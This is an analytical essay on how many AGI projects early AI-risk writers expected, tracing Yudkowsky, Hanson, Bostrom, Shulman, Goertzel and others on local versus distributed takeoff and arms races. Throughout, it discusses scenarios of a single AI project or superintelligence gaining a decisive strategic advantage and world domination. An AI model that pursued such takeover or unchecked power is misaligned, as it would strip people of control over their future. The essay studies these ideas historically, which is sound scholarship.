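# How many serious AGI projects early AI risk writing expected, and why

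## What is being counted

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason across a wide range of domains at roughly human level or above. In the 2000s and early 2010s, a small group of writers worked out what might go wrong if somebody built it. Most of them wrote as if a handful of AGI projects would decide the outcome, and some as if a single project would, quite possibly a small one. Today dozens of organisations have the money to train general-purpose AI models.

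Whether the early writers got the number of projects wrong depends on what they were counting, which they seldom spelled out. A writer who expected "a few projects" might have thought that few people would try to build AGI, or that hundreds would try and nearly all of them would be irrelevant.

### The vocabulary

*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum) explains AGI by contrast with Deep Blue, which could beat Garry Kasparov at chess but do almost nothing else. It adds that a system can be general without being very capable. Writers on risk usually mean something stronger, closer to the definition in GovAI's *New Survey*: AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

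The central idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, since designing machines is itself intellectual work. That machine could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid growth in AI capability that comes from AI improving AI.

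Whether such a process would take off or fizzle is an open question, which *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares to a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For AI, *k* is how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement it makes. If *k* is below 1, self-improvement peters out. If *k* is a little above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. If *k* is well above 1, and the AI can reinvest its gains at once without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory, it far outpaces everything around it. Yudkowsky uses the word FOOM for this very fast kind of explosion inside one project.

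The speed of a takeoff is a separate question from whether it is local or distributed. In a local takeoff, one project pulls ahead of the rest, while in a distributed takeoff, many projects and the wider economy speed up together because they copy and sell each other's improvements. Yudkowsky sketched an extreme version of each, with a "relatively small number of leading projects" in the local one and "many, many such AI projects" in the distributed one. So the number of projects was already one of the assumptions behind these scenarios, along with others, such as how much the projects keep secret and whether an improvement to one AI would work in another.

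"Decisive strategic advantage" comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead in technology and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), members of an online reading group applied the idea to historical cases. One proposed the United States just after the Manhattan Project, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry, and that the loss of a few cities would not have defeated it. Grace argued that even if the United States could have dominated the world that way, a small group inside the bomb project could hardly have done so, which is the point most relevant to small AGI projects. Strategists still use the term. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives it a section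 and quotes the AI analyst Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

Another term is "singleton", which means a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to solve all major global coordination problems. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) counts a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and even a moral code that everybody follows and enforces, so a singleton need not be a single machine. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form some kind of singleton. A single agency could create one by gaining a decisive lead in AI and using it to stop others from catching up.

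The number of projects before AGI can therefore differ from the number of powers after it. A hundred competing projects could end in a singleton if one pulled far ahead, and two could end in a lasting balance. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) divides the possible endings into a singleton, an "AI-oligopoly" of a few competing systems, and a world with an almost unlimited number of them. None of these endings implies a particular number of projects beforehand.

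### The writers

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000; it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute worked on "Friendly AI", or AI with goals that are good for people. According to notes kept by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Yudkowsky said in a 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own, and described the mission as "just go do it".

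Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was Yudkowsky's main opponent. The two argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, and MIRI collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky argued that a local takeoff was possible, while Hanson doubted that a small team could outpace the rest of the economy by improving its own tools.

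Bostrom, a philosopher, was the founding director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-term prospects. *Superintelligence* introduced the subject of AI risk to a much wider public and combined into one argument several ideas that had previously appeared mostly in blog posts and technical reports.

Carl Shulman, a researcher, wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate on brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Shulman also developed, with Stuart Armstrong and Bostrom, an early mathematical model of a race to build AI.

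Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, accepted in the comments on Grace's post that a very fast jump in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if the jump surprised the world. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

These people knew one another's work well, and some shared an institution. According to the encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the Future of Humanity Institute sponsored *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson was a research associate at the institute. Several of their texts assume a small number of projects, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be among strangers. However, the sharpest criticism of this view also came from within the group.

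### Attempts, contenders and projects that matter at takeoff

An *attempt* is any project with the stated aim of building AGI, whatever its chances. A *contender* is an attempt with the people, money and method to have a real chance of building AGI first. A *project that matters at takeoff* is a contender close enough to the leader to affect the outcome once AI begins to improve itself quickly.

Suppose in some year 60 organisations announce that they are building AGI. Most are start-ups with a website and a few staff, or university groups with a theory of the mind. Six have strong researchers, a lot of computing power and a method that works. The best of the six is three months ahead of the runner-up and 8, 12, 18 and 30 months ahead of the other four.

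Three people can give different figures for the number of AGI projects without disagreeing, because they are counting different things. The compiler of a directory might count 60, and an investor who wants to know which of them could succeed might count six. A theorist of fast takeoff might count one if the leader needs only a few weeks to get out of reach, or two if it needs four or five months.

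Questioning the speed of takeoff leads to a real disagreement about the count. If the leader needs two years to get out of reach, five of the six contenders can still compete, even though the number of projects hasn't changed. The count of projects that matter at takeoff therefore depends on how far behind the followers are compared with how long the takeoff lasts. In one case in Yudkowsky's sketch of a local takeoff, the nearest competitor is only seven days behind, but the leader grows fast enough to turn that delay into a huge lead. Only the leader would count in that case, even if a hundred well-funded laboratories were all a week behind.

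Attempts are the easiest of the three to count, but even their number is uncertain. The 2017 survey of AGI projects by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, found 45. Fitzgerald and colleagues updated it with a wider search and found 72 active in 2020. They also revised the 2017 figure to 70, so nearly all of the apparent increase came from the wider search. They treat 72 as a lower bound because they relied on public information and searched mainly in English. They separately list many groups that state a focus on AGI but show little sign of working on it. Those groups are also attempts by the definition above, so the full number was higher still.

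Deciding which attempts are contenders requires a view about what will work, and a project's size is a poor substitute for one. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that the largest projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI, and two academic efforts in Lausanne to understand and simulate brains, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Someone listing contenders in 2020 would have put both brain projects near the top if they expected AGI to come from neuroscience, and left them off if they expected it to come from training ever larger neural networks.

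In a conversation recorded by GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, the programmer and donor Jaan Tallinn responded to the objection that a huge amount of AI research was going on outside the Singularity Institute. He doubted that the companies in question would produce AGI, "with the possible exception of Google", and thought neuroscientists and AGI start-ups were likelier to do so. He was judging which groups might build AGI, not how many people worked on AI, and his judgement rested on a guess about which methods would work. Dario Amodei, who also took part, wondered whether the whole comparison to defusing a bomb was mistaken. Ten years later he co-founded Anthropic, now one of the leading AI developers.

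### Why the number seemed to matter

The number of projects matters first of all because it affects how far ahead the best one is likely to be. In the 2008 debate, Hanson listed the number of competitors among the factors that decide how much the winner of a competition wins by. With more competitors, he wrote, "the best exceeds the second best less, but exceeds the average more". For example, if each project's capability is a random number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, the average gap between the best and second best is about 33 points with two projects and 10 with nine. The gap between the best and the average project grows from about 17 points to 40.

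This assumes that the projects' luck is independent and that they start with similar resources, which isn't true of real projects. Hanson listed more than a dozen other factors, including how unequal the competitors' resources are, how easily information leaks between them, and whether quality depends on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. Of his additions, he stressed how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further progress. If that loop is fast enough, a narrow lead is enough, and the number of rivals matters much less.

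Whether a long lead would be good is a separate question. A project far ahead of the field might use its advantage to prevent an arms race, or to take power for itself. Bostrom thought a singleton could solve coordination problems that a divided world cannot, but that if it went bad, there would be no other society to compete with it, invade it or take in its refugees.

The number of projects also affects safety before anyone has won the race. Testing and precautions take time, and a project with a rival two weeks behind has less time to spare than one with a two-year lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem, and in the model adding teams raises the danger in most situations. The relevant count here is the number of projects that the leader believes to be contenders, because projects it knows are hopeless don't pressure it to hurry.

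An agreement to slow down or to share safety measures has to cover more than the leading contenders. If the six contenders in the example all stopped for five years, some of the other 54 attempts could use that time to catch up, so a durable agreement would also need to bind those attempts, or at least the ones able to raise the money. The survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues found that most of the 72 projects were in the United States or allied countries, which would make common rules easier to reach. The gap in size between projects also suggested that policymakers could concentrate on the larger ones. But about half of the projects published their code, which anyone in the world could use to continue the work.

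## What the early texts said about the number of projects

Hardly any of the early texts give a figure for the number of AGI projects. They describe scenarios, and readers have to infer the number from how many projects appear in each one and how far apart they are. Most of the scenarios have a single project that matters at takeoff, and very few include the number of earlier attempts.

A scenario is weak evidence of how many projects its author expected, because someone explaining how one AI could take over the world will write about one AI, whatever they think of the rest of the field. It also helps to look at who runs the projects, because far more groups could build AGI if a few friends can do it than if only a superpower can.

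### An institute that planned to build AGI itself

The Singularity Institute began as an AGI project. In 2000 it declared that it "seriously intends to build a true general intelligence", according to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay also includes Yudkowsky's forecast that the job would take 5 to 20 years, and probably 8 to 10. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described the work needed to get from the world of 2000 to "the Singularity", by which he meant the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The plan was to build a "seed AI", a program that improves itself until "it can decide what to do next".

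In these early forecasts, the institute was racing against nanotechnology. Yudkowsky once estimated that self-improving AI would realistically arrive in 2020, that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015, and that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving. He was in a hurry because he thought humanity might destroy itself before AI arrived. Other AGI teams were not a factor in the estimate.

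The Singularity Institute kept its plan to build AGI for years. A blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), quotes the institute's description of itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". In 2006 the institute used its website to ask donors for money to create a self-improving AI. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) relayed news of a $400,000 matching challenge for a long-term research programme, backed by PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel.

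An organisation that hopes to build the first AGI on this kind of budget must believe that a small team can compete. It need not believe that few others are trying, and the institute's appeals do not indicate the number of attempts.

Yudkowsky (2008) made a more general case for relying on one project in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The draft has a 2007 copyright notice and describes the field as of 2006. Yudkowsky sorted strategies for dealing with AI by how many people must cooperate. Some need everybody, some need a majority, and "local" strategies need only enough talent and money in one place. He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because raising $100 million is hard but much easier than changing politics across the world.

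The $100 million was only an example, not a budget. It is 250 times the 2007 matching challenge, but plenty of companies could have afforded it, so if Yudkowsky expected few serious competitors, it can't have been because few organisations had the money. He thought AGI was unfashionable and that hardly anyone was thinking about Friendly AI. The chapter implies that one good project could be enough, and sets no limit on the number of bad ones.

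### The 2008 debate

Hanson opened the blog debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves its own tools, uses them to make still better ones, and keeps the main improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson then compared it with a real team, led by Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 the team gave a famous demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson had raised the idea of a lone small project in order to argue against it, and asked why anyone should expect a small AI team to take over the world when Engelbart's team had come nowhere near doing so.

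Hanson did not expect a leading project. He wrote that most tools need thousands of small insights, which "accumulate from a large community of tool builders and users", and he expected the same of AI. This distributed takeoff could still be fast. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's prediction that the world economy would double in somewhere between a month and a year. If Hanson was right, the number of AGI projects may mean little, because AI would come from many contributors, as the Industrial Revolution did.

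Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull away from the rest, even though he knew of many attempts to build AGI. In his exchange with Hanson, he remarked on "the diversity of architectures proposed at any AGI conference I've attended". The designs differed so much that he found it very hard to imagine any two of the systems directly trading what they had learned. He described the field as one in which "all the attempted AGI projects have completely incommensurable architectures", so an improvement to one would be of no use to another.

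This variety was part of Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff, since a project whose rivals can't use its improvements keeps the benefit to itself. The argument would hold for twenty incompatible projects as well as for three. His 2008 writing about a single project therefore reflects his judgement about takeoff, and is very weak evidence of how many people he expected to try to build AGI.

He also considered a world in which many AIs trade improvements. He argued that humans would fall behind there too, because nobody can easily install those improvements in a human brain. The number of projects mattered to his forecast of a local takeoff, but he thought AI would be dangerous either way.

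### States and open-source projects

Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) is about governments, whereas Yudkowsky wrote about research teams. Shulman addressed a dispute over whether regulation could slow the development of generally intelligent software. Some people had argued that regulation would fail because countries compete with each other, and a few of them cited the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman examined how far the nuclear comparison holds.

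Shulman (2011) set out the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons. In an intelligence explosion, a small lead in research could become a huge military gap. Developing AI would carry a high risk of accidental catastrophe, and treaties would be harder to verify and enforce. States would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate. Shulman suggested that an AI arms race under these conditions might be "winner-take-all".

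Shulman's argument concerns a race between states and doesn't depend on how many take part. Nine countries had nuclear weapons in 2009, so the nuclear comparison suggests fewer than ten. The number could be lower if some countries held back. Shulman mentions the philosopher David Chalmers's idea of "motivational defeaters", reasons why humanity might choose not to build an AI it could build. An arms race would weaken those reasons.

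Shulman wrote as a member of the Singularity Institute, so the institute's writing included two quite different pictures, a small research team and an arms race between states. In both, the leader could end up far ahead of everyone else. But they differ greatly on who counts as a contender, and the small-team picture was not the view of the whole institute.

Other people in the same circles preferred a world with many AIs. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave a talk at Stanford in October 2007, with Yudkowsky in the audience. A commenter on Grace's post transcribed part of it. Omohundro proposed "a large ecology of intelligent agents and humans" under a constitution that all of them would want to uphold. He thought humans would probably be too slow to monitor the AIs, so the AIs would monitor each other. His proposal concerns the world after AGI and doesn't settle how many projects would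 develop AGI, because one company could in principle build all the AIs.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to organise the AGI conferences, wanted the development itself to be open. In 2008 he launched OpenCog, an open-source AGI project whose code anyone could download, run and change. He had worked with the Singularity Institute, but in October 2010 he published a critique, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "scary idea" was that an AGI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless its builders had first proved that it was friendly. Goertzel didn't think anyone had made a convincing case for this. He wanted people to build early AGI systems and learn about safety from how they behaved. Readers of the forum LessWrong were already arguing over the institute's claims, and some comments on Goertzel's essay link back to an earlier thread, *Should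 I believe what the SIAI claims?*

Open source makes projects hard to count. If 50 groups run and modify the same program, that could count as one project or 50. If the program works, all 50 have something close to the best system, and any group that wants a lead would have to get it some other way, perhaps by buying more computers. Goertzel's alternative therefore implies more contenders than the Singularity Institute's plan, with smaller leads. It doesn't guarantee that power stays spread out. Goertzel also coined the term "AI Nanny" for a powerful AI that would monitor other AI development, which is close to a singleton.

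### A brain in a box in a basement

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming or industry had. The number of projects was not part of the motion.

Yudkowsky's opening speech contains the best-known image of the small AGI project, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a programming team combines some deep new insights with published research, works in its basement for a while, and comes up with an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Yudkowsky compared this team to the "wannabe" AGI teams of the day, so he knew of more than one. He expected one project to cross the threshold first, after which the others would hardly matter.

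He also joked about secrecy. He told the audience that the Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. When someone asked whether the team would release anything before it could take over the world, he replied, "We were not planning to have any windows in the basement."

Hanson answered that other teams would be working in basements too. Each team would find small improvements and share them, the others would build them into their own machines, and all the machines would improve together. One team could win only if its machine had an advantage large enough to beat everyone else's combined efforts. He pointed out that Edinburgh gained something from being early in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world.

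The transcript of this debate differs somewhat from how people remember it. Yudkowsky told the audience that he had stolen the basement phrase, now associated with him, from somebody else. The team in his story relies on other people's published work, so it isn't cut off from the world. Hanson accepted that a local explosion was possible, though it is easy to remember him as ruling it out. He said of Yudkowsky that there was "a chance he's right", that somebody ought to be working on it, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate.

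Hanson even described a local scenario that he found believable, involving brain emulation. Because an emulation is useless until it is right, and then works as well as a person, the first group to succeed would cross a sharp threshold. If computers were cheap by then, that group could run a great many copies at once. Hanson thought this fairly unlikely, because he expected computing to still be expensive when the other technologies were ready. If brain scanning turned out to be the last technology to arrive, he expected a big consortium to form to pay for it.

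The institute was further from building anything than the jokes suggest. In notes of a conversation from February that year, GiveWell (2011) recorded that the institute's main activities included theoretical work, publishing to gain prestige, and "laying the groundwork for building an FAI (Friendly AI) team in the future". The institute still wanted a project of its own, but it did not yet have the team.

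### From 2012 to *Superintelligence*

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute, published *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a survey of the arguments. They expected governments and private groups to put large resources into AI once it looked within reach, because of the advantage of being first. They gave no number, but their prediction suggests that many projects would join late, which fits badly with the idea that a small team would have no competitors near the end.

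Yudkowsky's 2013 report describes a few leading projects in a local takeoff and very many in a distributed one, but gives no number for either. By then he was less definite about who would build the first AGI. He expected better algorithms to matter more than hardware, but could not rule out that a large agency would build it first using huge amounts of computing power.

In a conversation about strategy that October, which Open Philanthropy recorded, Yudkowsky said that the project did not necessarily "have to be in MIRI's basement". It would be "some project" whose members had, from the start, taken the dangers far more seriously than any existing AI project did. He had never had much hope of making the AI of "a random AGI project 30 years from now" safe by handing over some results. Both remarks assume that other projects would exist. He thought few projects could do the job safely, which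 is a stricter test than being a contender.

In the same month, Armstrong and colleagues published their race model, in which "several development teams" try to build the first AI. The teams have no names, nationalities or budgets. The model's plots show how the risk changes with two teams and with five, but these numbers are not forecasts.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) asks whether a single project will get far enough ahead to dictate the future. The chapter on this question doesn't estimate how many projects there will be. A later chapter reuses the two- and five-team plots as an illustration. Bostrom also looked at historical technology races and, according to Grace's summary, found that the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next project.

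Bostrom's book doesn't give a specific number of projects, but it ties the number to the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasted only days or weeks, Bostrom thought, the first project would almost certainly finish its takeoff before a second one started. If it lasted years or decades, several projects could be taking off at the same time. He was counting only projects in takeoff, so his view is compatible with any number of attempts to build AGI.

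Bostrom also left open what kind of project might succeed. He thought a route to superintelligence other than AI would probably need a large project, but that a small team might succeed with AI if most of the necessary insights were already public and it only had to put them together. He distinguished between the people who work on a project and the people who control it, since a government could take over a project that it hadn't started. A government could easily spot large projects, but it might miss a small one that had been secret from the beginning. One member of Grace's reading group concluded that governments would find it easier to nationalise the most successful projects than to ban all of them, which only makes sense if there are more attempts than contenders.

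Christiano wrote a dissent for the same reading group. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group that keeps an invention to itself soon falls behind the rest of the world, and it can earn more by selling or leasing the invention. War is an exception, since sharing a technology may help the enemy. Even then, he expected groups to form coalitions and pool their technology until there were "at most a handful of competing factions". This number is also small, but Christiano was counting alliances, each of which could contain many companies and laboratories.

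### Companies enter the picture

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom listed Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu among the leading developers whose researchers regularly published their work. He also mentioned the recently founded OpenAI, and didn't present these as a complete list of contenders. The typical project was now a division of a large company, and a small team in a basement had become one possibility among several.

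Bostrom expected that if developers published their algorithms and code, more actors would be close to the frontier, with smaller gaps between them, because they would then differ mainly in computing power and data. He gave no number here either.

Whether those actors would be large or small depended on what was holding AI back. Openness would favour whoever was already rich if the limit was computing power, but small groups if only a single idea was missing. Bostrom explained the second case with a simple model in which researchers find key ideas independently, at a steady rate, and a project succeeds when it has all the ideas it needs. Suppose that each researcher has a 1% chance of finding any given idea within ten years. If one idea is missing, 50 people working alone have about a 40% chance that at least one of them succeeds, the same as a laboratory with 50 staff. If three ideas are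 missing and nobody shares, the laboratory's chance is about 6%, while the chance that any of the 50 people working alone succeeds is about 1 in 20,000. Sharing ideas can therefore give small projects a realistic chance where they had almost none.

Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who thought the best defence against the misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Musk's position was close to Goertzel's, but OpenAI was much better funded than Goertzel's organisation.

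OpenAI's 2018 Charter said that OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, and that it worried about a race in the final stages that left no time for safety. If another project with good values and a concern for safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start helping it. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

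The Charter contains no number, but its promise to join a project that is about to succeed only works if there are few contenders. OpenAI would have to be able to tell which project that was, and joining it would have to make a real difference to the race. If 20 companies were level, helping one would leave 19 still competing. The promise doesn't depend on how many other projects attempt AGI without becoming contenders.

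### The texts side by side

| Text | Year | Number stated or implied | Type of count | Kind of project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, *The Plan to Singularity*, and the Singularity Institute's appeals | 2000–2007 | None stated; one could be enough | Contenders | Small non-profit team |
| Yudkowsky, chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* | 2008 | None stated; one could be enough | Contenders | One team with enough talent and money |
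| Hanson and Yudkowsky, blog debate: Yudkowsky's side | 2008 | Many attempts, of which one pulls away | Attempts; projects that matter at takeoff | Research team with its own design |
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, blog debate: Hanson's side | 2008 | Very many | No separate count, because the whole economy takes part | Firms, researchers and users |
| Goertzel, OpenCog and the "Scary Idea" critique | 2008–2010 | None stated; many groups could share one program | Attempts and contenders | Open-source community |
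| Shulman, papers on arms races | 2009–2011 | None stated; a few states implied, with perhaps one winner | Contenders; projects that matter at takeoff | State programme |
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, Jane Street debate: Yudkowsky's side | 2011 | One | Projects that matter at takeoff | Basement team |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion* | 2012 | None stated; more entrants as AGI gets closer | Contenders | Governments and private groups |
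| Yudkowsky, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* | 2013 | A few leading projects if local, very many if distributed | Contenders; projects that matter at takeoff | Small team, or possibly a large agency |
| Armstrong and colleagues, race model | 2013 | "Several" | Contenders | Unspecified teams |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | None stated; one if takeoff is fast, perhaps several if slow | Projects that matter at takeoff | Small team, large project or state takeover |
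| Christiano's dissent, in Grace's reading group | 2014 | At most a handful in wartime | Factions, each with many members | Coalitions |
| Bostrom, paper on openness | 2017 | None stated; more if development is open | Contenders | Companies, national projects or a garage |
| OpenAI's Charter | 2018 | None stated; few implied | Contenders | AI laboratories |

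## The argument that AGI needed a few ideas rather than large resources

A small team with little money turns up again and again in the early texts, from the Singularity Institute's plans for itself to Bostrom's account of who might succeed. Behind it lay a view about what AGI still needed. If the missing ingredient was insight, a few clever people could supply it, and a rich company had no great advantage over them. No single text sets out the whole argument, but the parts fit together as follows:

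1. Intelligence rests on a small number of deep ideas about algorithms.
2. Existing computers are already fast enough to run a human-level mind, once somebody has those ideas.
3. A small team with the ideas can therefore finish first, without much money.
4. Very few people are able to find the ideas.
5. There will therefore be few contenders.

Steps 1 to 3 alone point to many contenders. If AGI takes five good programmers and a room full of ordinary computers, many companies, universities and groups of friends can afford to try. The small number in step 5 comes entirely from step 4. Suppose 20,000 groups could pay for such a project. If one group in 5,000 includes somebody who can find the ideas, there are four contenders, but if one in 100 does, there are 200.

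Step 4 also covers only discovering the ideas. It took Newton and Leibniz to invent calculus, but teenagers now learn it at school. Once a team publishes its work, or a member leaves for another job, far more people can use the ideas than could have found them.

### Yudkowsky on hardware

Yudkowsky's estimate of the resources needed to build AGI fell over time. In 1999, somebody on a mailing list asked whether he had started to build his self-improving "seed AI". Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, replied that besides designing it, he had to make sure there was an internet capable of running it and a community of programmers capable of writing it. In a note he later added to *The Plan to Singularity*, he expected a private research team to design the seed AI, possibly "using fewer resources than previously thought".

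In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that a mind roughly as formidable as a human one could run on a desktop computer of the day, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996" (debate book, p. 257). He called this a "very rough eyeball estimate", with "no real numbers behind it". The roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted in 1988 that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had forecast the computers well but had probably overestimated what a mind requires.

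The estimate rested partly on a comparison between neurons and processors. A neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second, while a processor in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second. So a thought that takes a person one second can involve only about 100 steps in sequence, however many neurons work in parallel. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain's parallelism was mostly a way to compensate for this slowness by looking up stored answers (p. 266). A well-designed program wouldn't need to do this, and might think faster than a person while using less total computing power.

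Yudkowsky also argued from evolution. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so human intelligence would probably have evolved much sooner if it had only required a bigger brain (p. 613). He concluded that better algorithms accounted for most of the difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence. When he ranked what makes minds powerful, he put quality first, size and speed second, and number last (p. 601). He saw no point in forecasting AI from graphs of computing power (p. 618), and he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware in an intelligence explosion (p. 627).

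He also allowed that the opposite could happen. On page 604 he names a hedge fund, academia, Google and a government as places where the successful project might be. One of the three ways he describes for an intelligence explosion to start there is that somebody with money throws "an unprecedented amount of computing power" at algorithms that can make some use of it. The large agency he could not rule out on page 628 would have run its AI on huge amounts of hardware from the beginning.

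Another of Yudkowsky's arguments from evolution counts against step 3. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with less, and extra thinking were worth little, evolution would shrink the brain and free the energy for something else, such as the immune system. But our ancestors' brains grew. Yudkowsky inferred that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable (pp. 614–615), and he thought better AI algorithms could likewise make additional computing power more valuable.

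If so, a good idea is most useful to whoever has the most computing power. Suppose a team of five finds the missing algorithm and a company with 10,000 times as much computing power learns of it a month later. The company may well overtake the team. The team keeps its advantage only if it keeps the algorithm secret, or if its AI improves so quickly that a month's head start is enough.

### Who could find the ideas

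The evidence for step 4 is thin. Some of it comes from *So you want to be a seed AI programmer*, a page Yudkowsky wrote in 2003 for people who hoped to join the institute's project. The blog post *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) quotes several passages. Yudkowsky warned that there might be only "a limited number of slots for nongeniuses", and that competition for them would be tight. He was tempted to say that a doctorate in AI would be "negatively useful". He also said he wrote much of the page to scare people away. When the blogger asked him about it in 2017, he compared it to an old scientific paper that its author would no longer write, but did not retract it.

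Others around the project also preferred to have very few people. In *Fwd: Introduction*, Justin Corwin (2005) passed on a remark by Michael Wilson, who took part in discussions of seed AI design. Wilson favoured a single theorist, provided they built on earlier work and studied how others had failed. He was sceptical about "the real value of a large implementation team".

These are opinions about whom to recruit, and neither man estimated how many suitable people there were. The institute was also looking for people to build *Friendly* AI, which Yudkowsky considered much harder than building just any AI, so a careless project could manage with less talent. His list on page 604 includes two routes that require no deep understanding of intelligence, which are to spend a great deal on computing power or to let a "soup of self-modifying systems" evolve, with a program that selects the fittest.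 If either could work, a shortage of geniuses wouldn't keep the number of contenders down.

The history of cryptography gives another reason for doubt. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may resemble AI more closely than rockets or bombs do, because they don't require building a factory. He mentions two ideas that let people exchange secret messages without sharing a key beforehand. Academic researchers discovered them in 1976 and 1978, and it later emerged that British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s. Each idea was deep but fairly simple in hindsight, and at least two groups found it independently within a few years.

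It is only one case, and Bostrom used it to show how long a leader stays ahead, not how common talent is. But it fits a familiar pattern in science, where several people make the same discovery at about the same time because earlier work has put it within reach. In such cases, the number of people who could have made the discovery depends heavily on how much their predecessors had done.

### Bostrom and the last missing piece

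Bostrom says on page 83 of his book that AI might need a very large research programme or only a small group, and that "a lone hacker scenario cannot be excluded either". He argues that a small group or one person could succeed if other scientists had already published all but the last of the necessary insights.

In Bostrom's view, whether a small project could plausibly build AGI depends on the AI's design. If the AI has many parts that people must tune to work together and then fill with knowledge by hand, building it probably takes a large project. If it is a simple system that works once its builders get a few basic principles right, a small team or one person might be able to build it.

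The small team has an easier task in Bostrom's version than in Yudkowsky's, because it only has to notice what is still missing, not work out the nature of intelligence. This makes it more plausible that a small team could win, but it weakens step 4, because everyone else can read the same papers. If 500 groups have all the pieces but one, any of them might find the last piece, and the winner may just be lucky. Bostrom's argument therefore supports the claim that the winning project would be small much better than the claim that there would be few contenders.

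Bostrom drew a similar conclusion about governments. On page 84 he wrote that AI research "requires only a personal computer", and that people could do some of the theory with pen and paper. A government that wanted to keep track of the leading project might need to watch only the few projects with the most resources. To prevent all work on AGI, it would have to watch far more widely, because many small projects and individuals could make at least some progress. Even so, he thought it would not be too hard to identify most of the capable people with a serious, long-standing interest in AGI, since they publish papers, speak at conferences and post on forums.

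In both of Bostrom's cases, the size of the project depends on how complicated the design is. Neither case covers a design that is simple to describe but takes enormous computing power to train, such as that of a modern language model.

### Hanson on content and small improvements

Hanson thought the dispute depended on how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking were. In his view, Yudkowsky's scenario would follow if a single insight let one AI find the next faster than all other research teams combined. In a summary written after the 2011 debate, Hanson explained why he thought such insights were rare (pp. 494–498).

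Hanson first responded to Yudkowsky's argument that the gulf between humans and chimpanzees is a sign of what a better mental design can do. He attributed the gulf to culture. Humans had language, free hands and wide ranges, so they could pass on what they learned and put it to use. Chimpanzees have some culture too, but below a certain threshold it brings only minor benefits. On this account, a slightly better brain could lead to the conquest of the planet without a brilliant new architecture.

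Yudkowsky had also pointed out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which might mean that a single underlying feature makes minds better. Hanson replied that there were other explanations, such as a general difference in brain chemistry, or clever people having children with each other. As for AGI researchers' interest in grand designs, he noted that they were a small community and that the vast majority of AI researchers worked on small insights.

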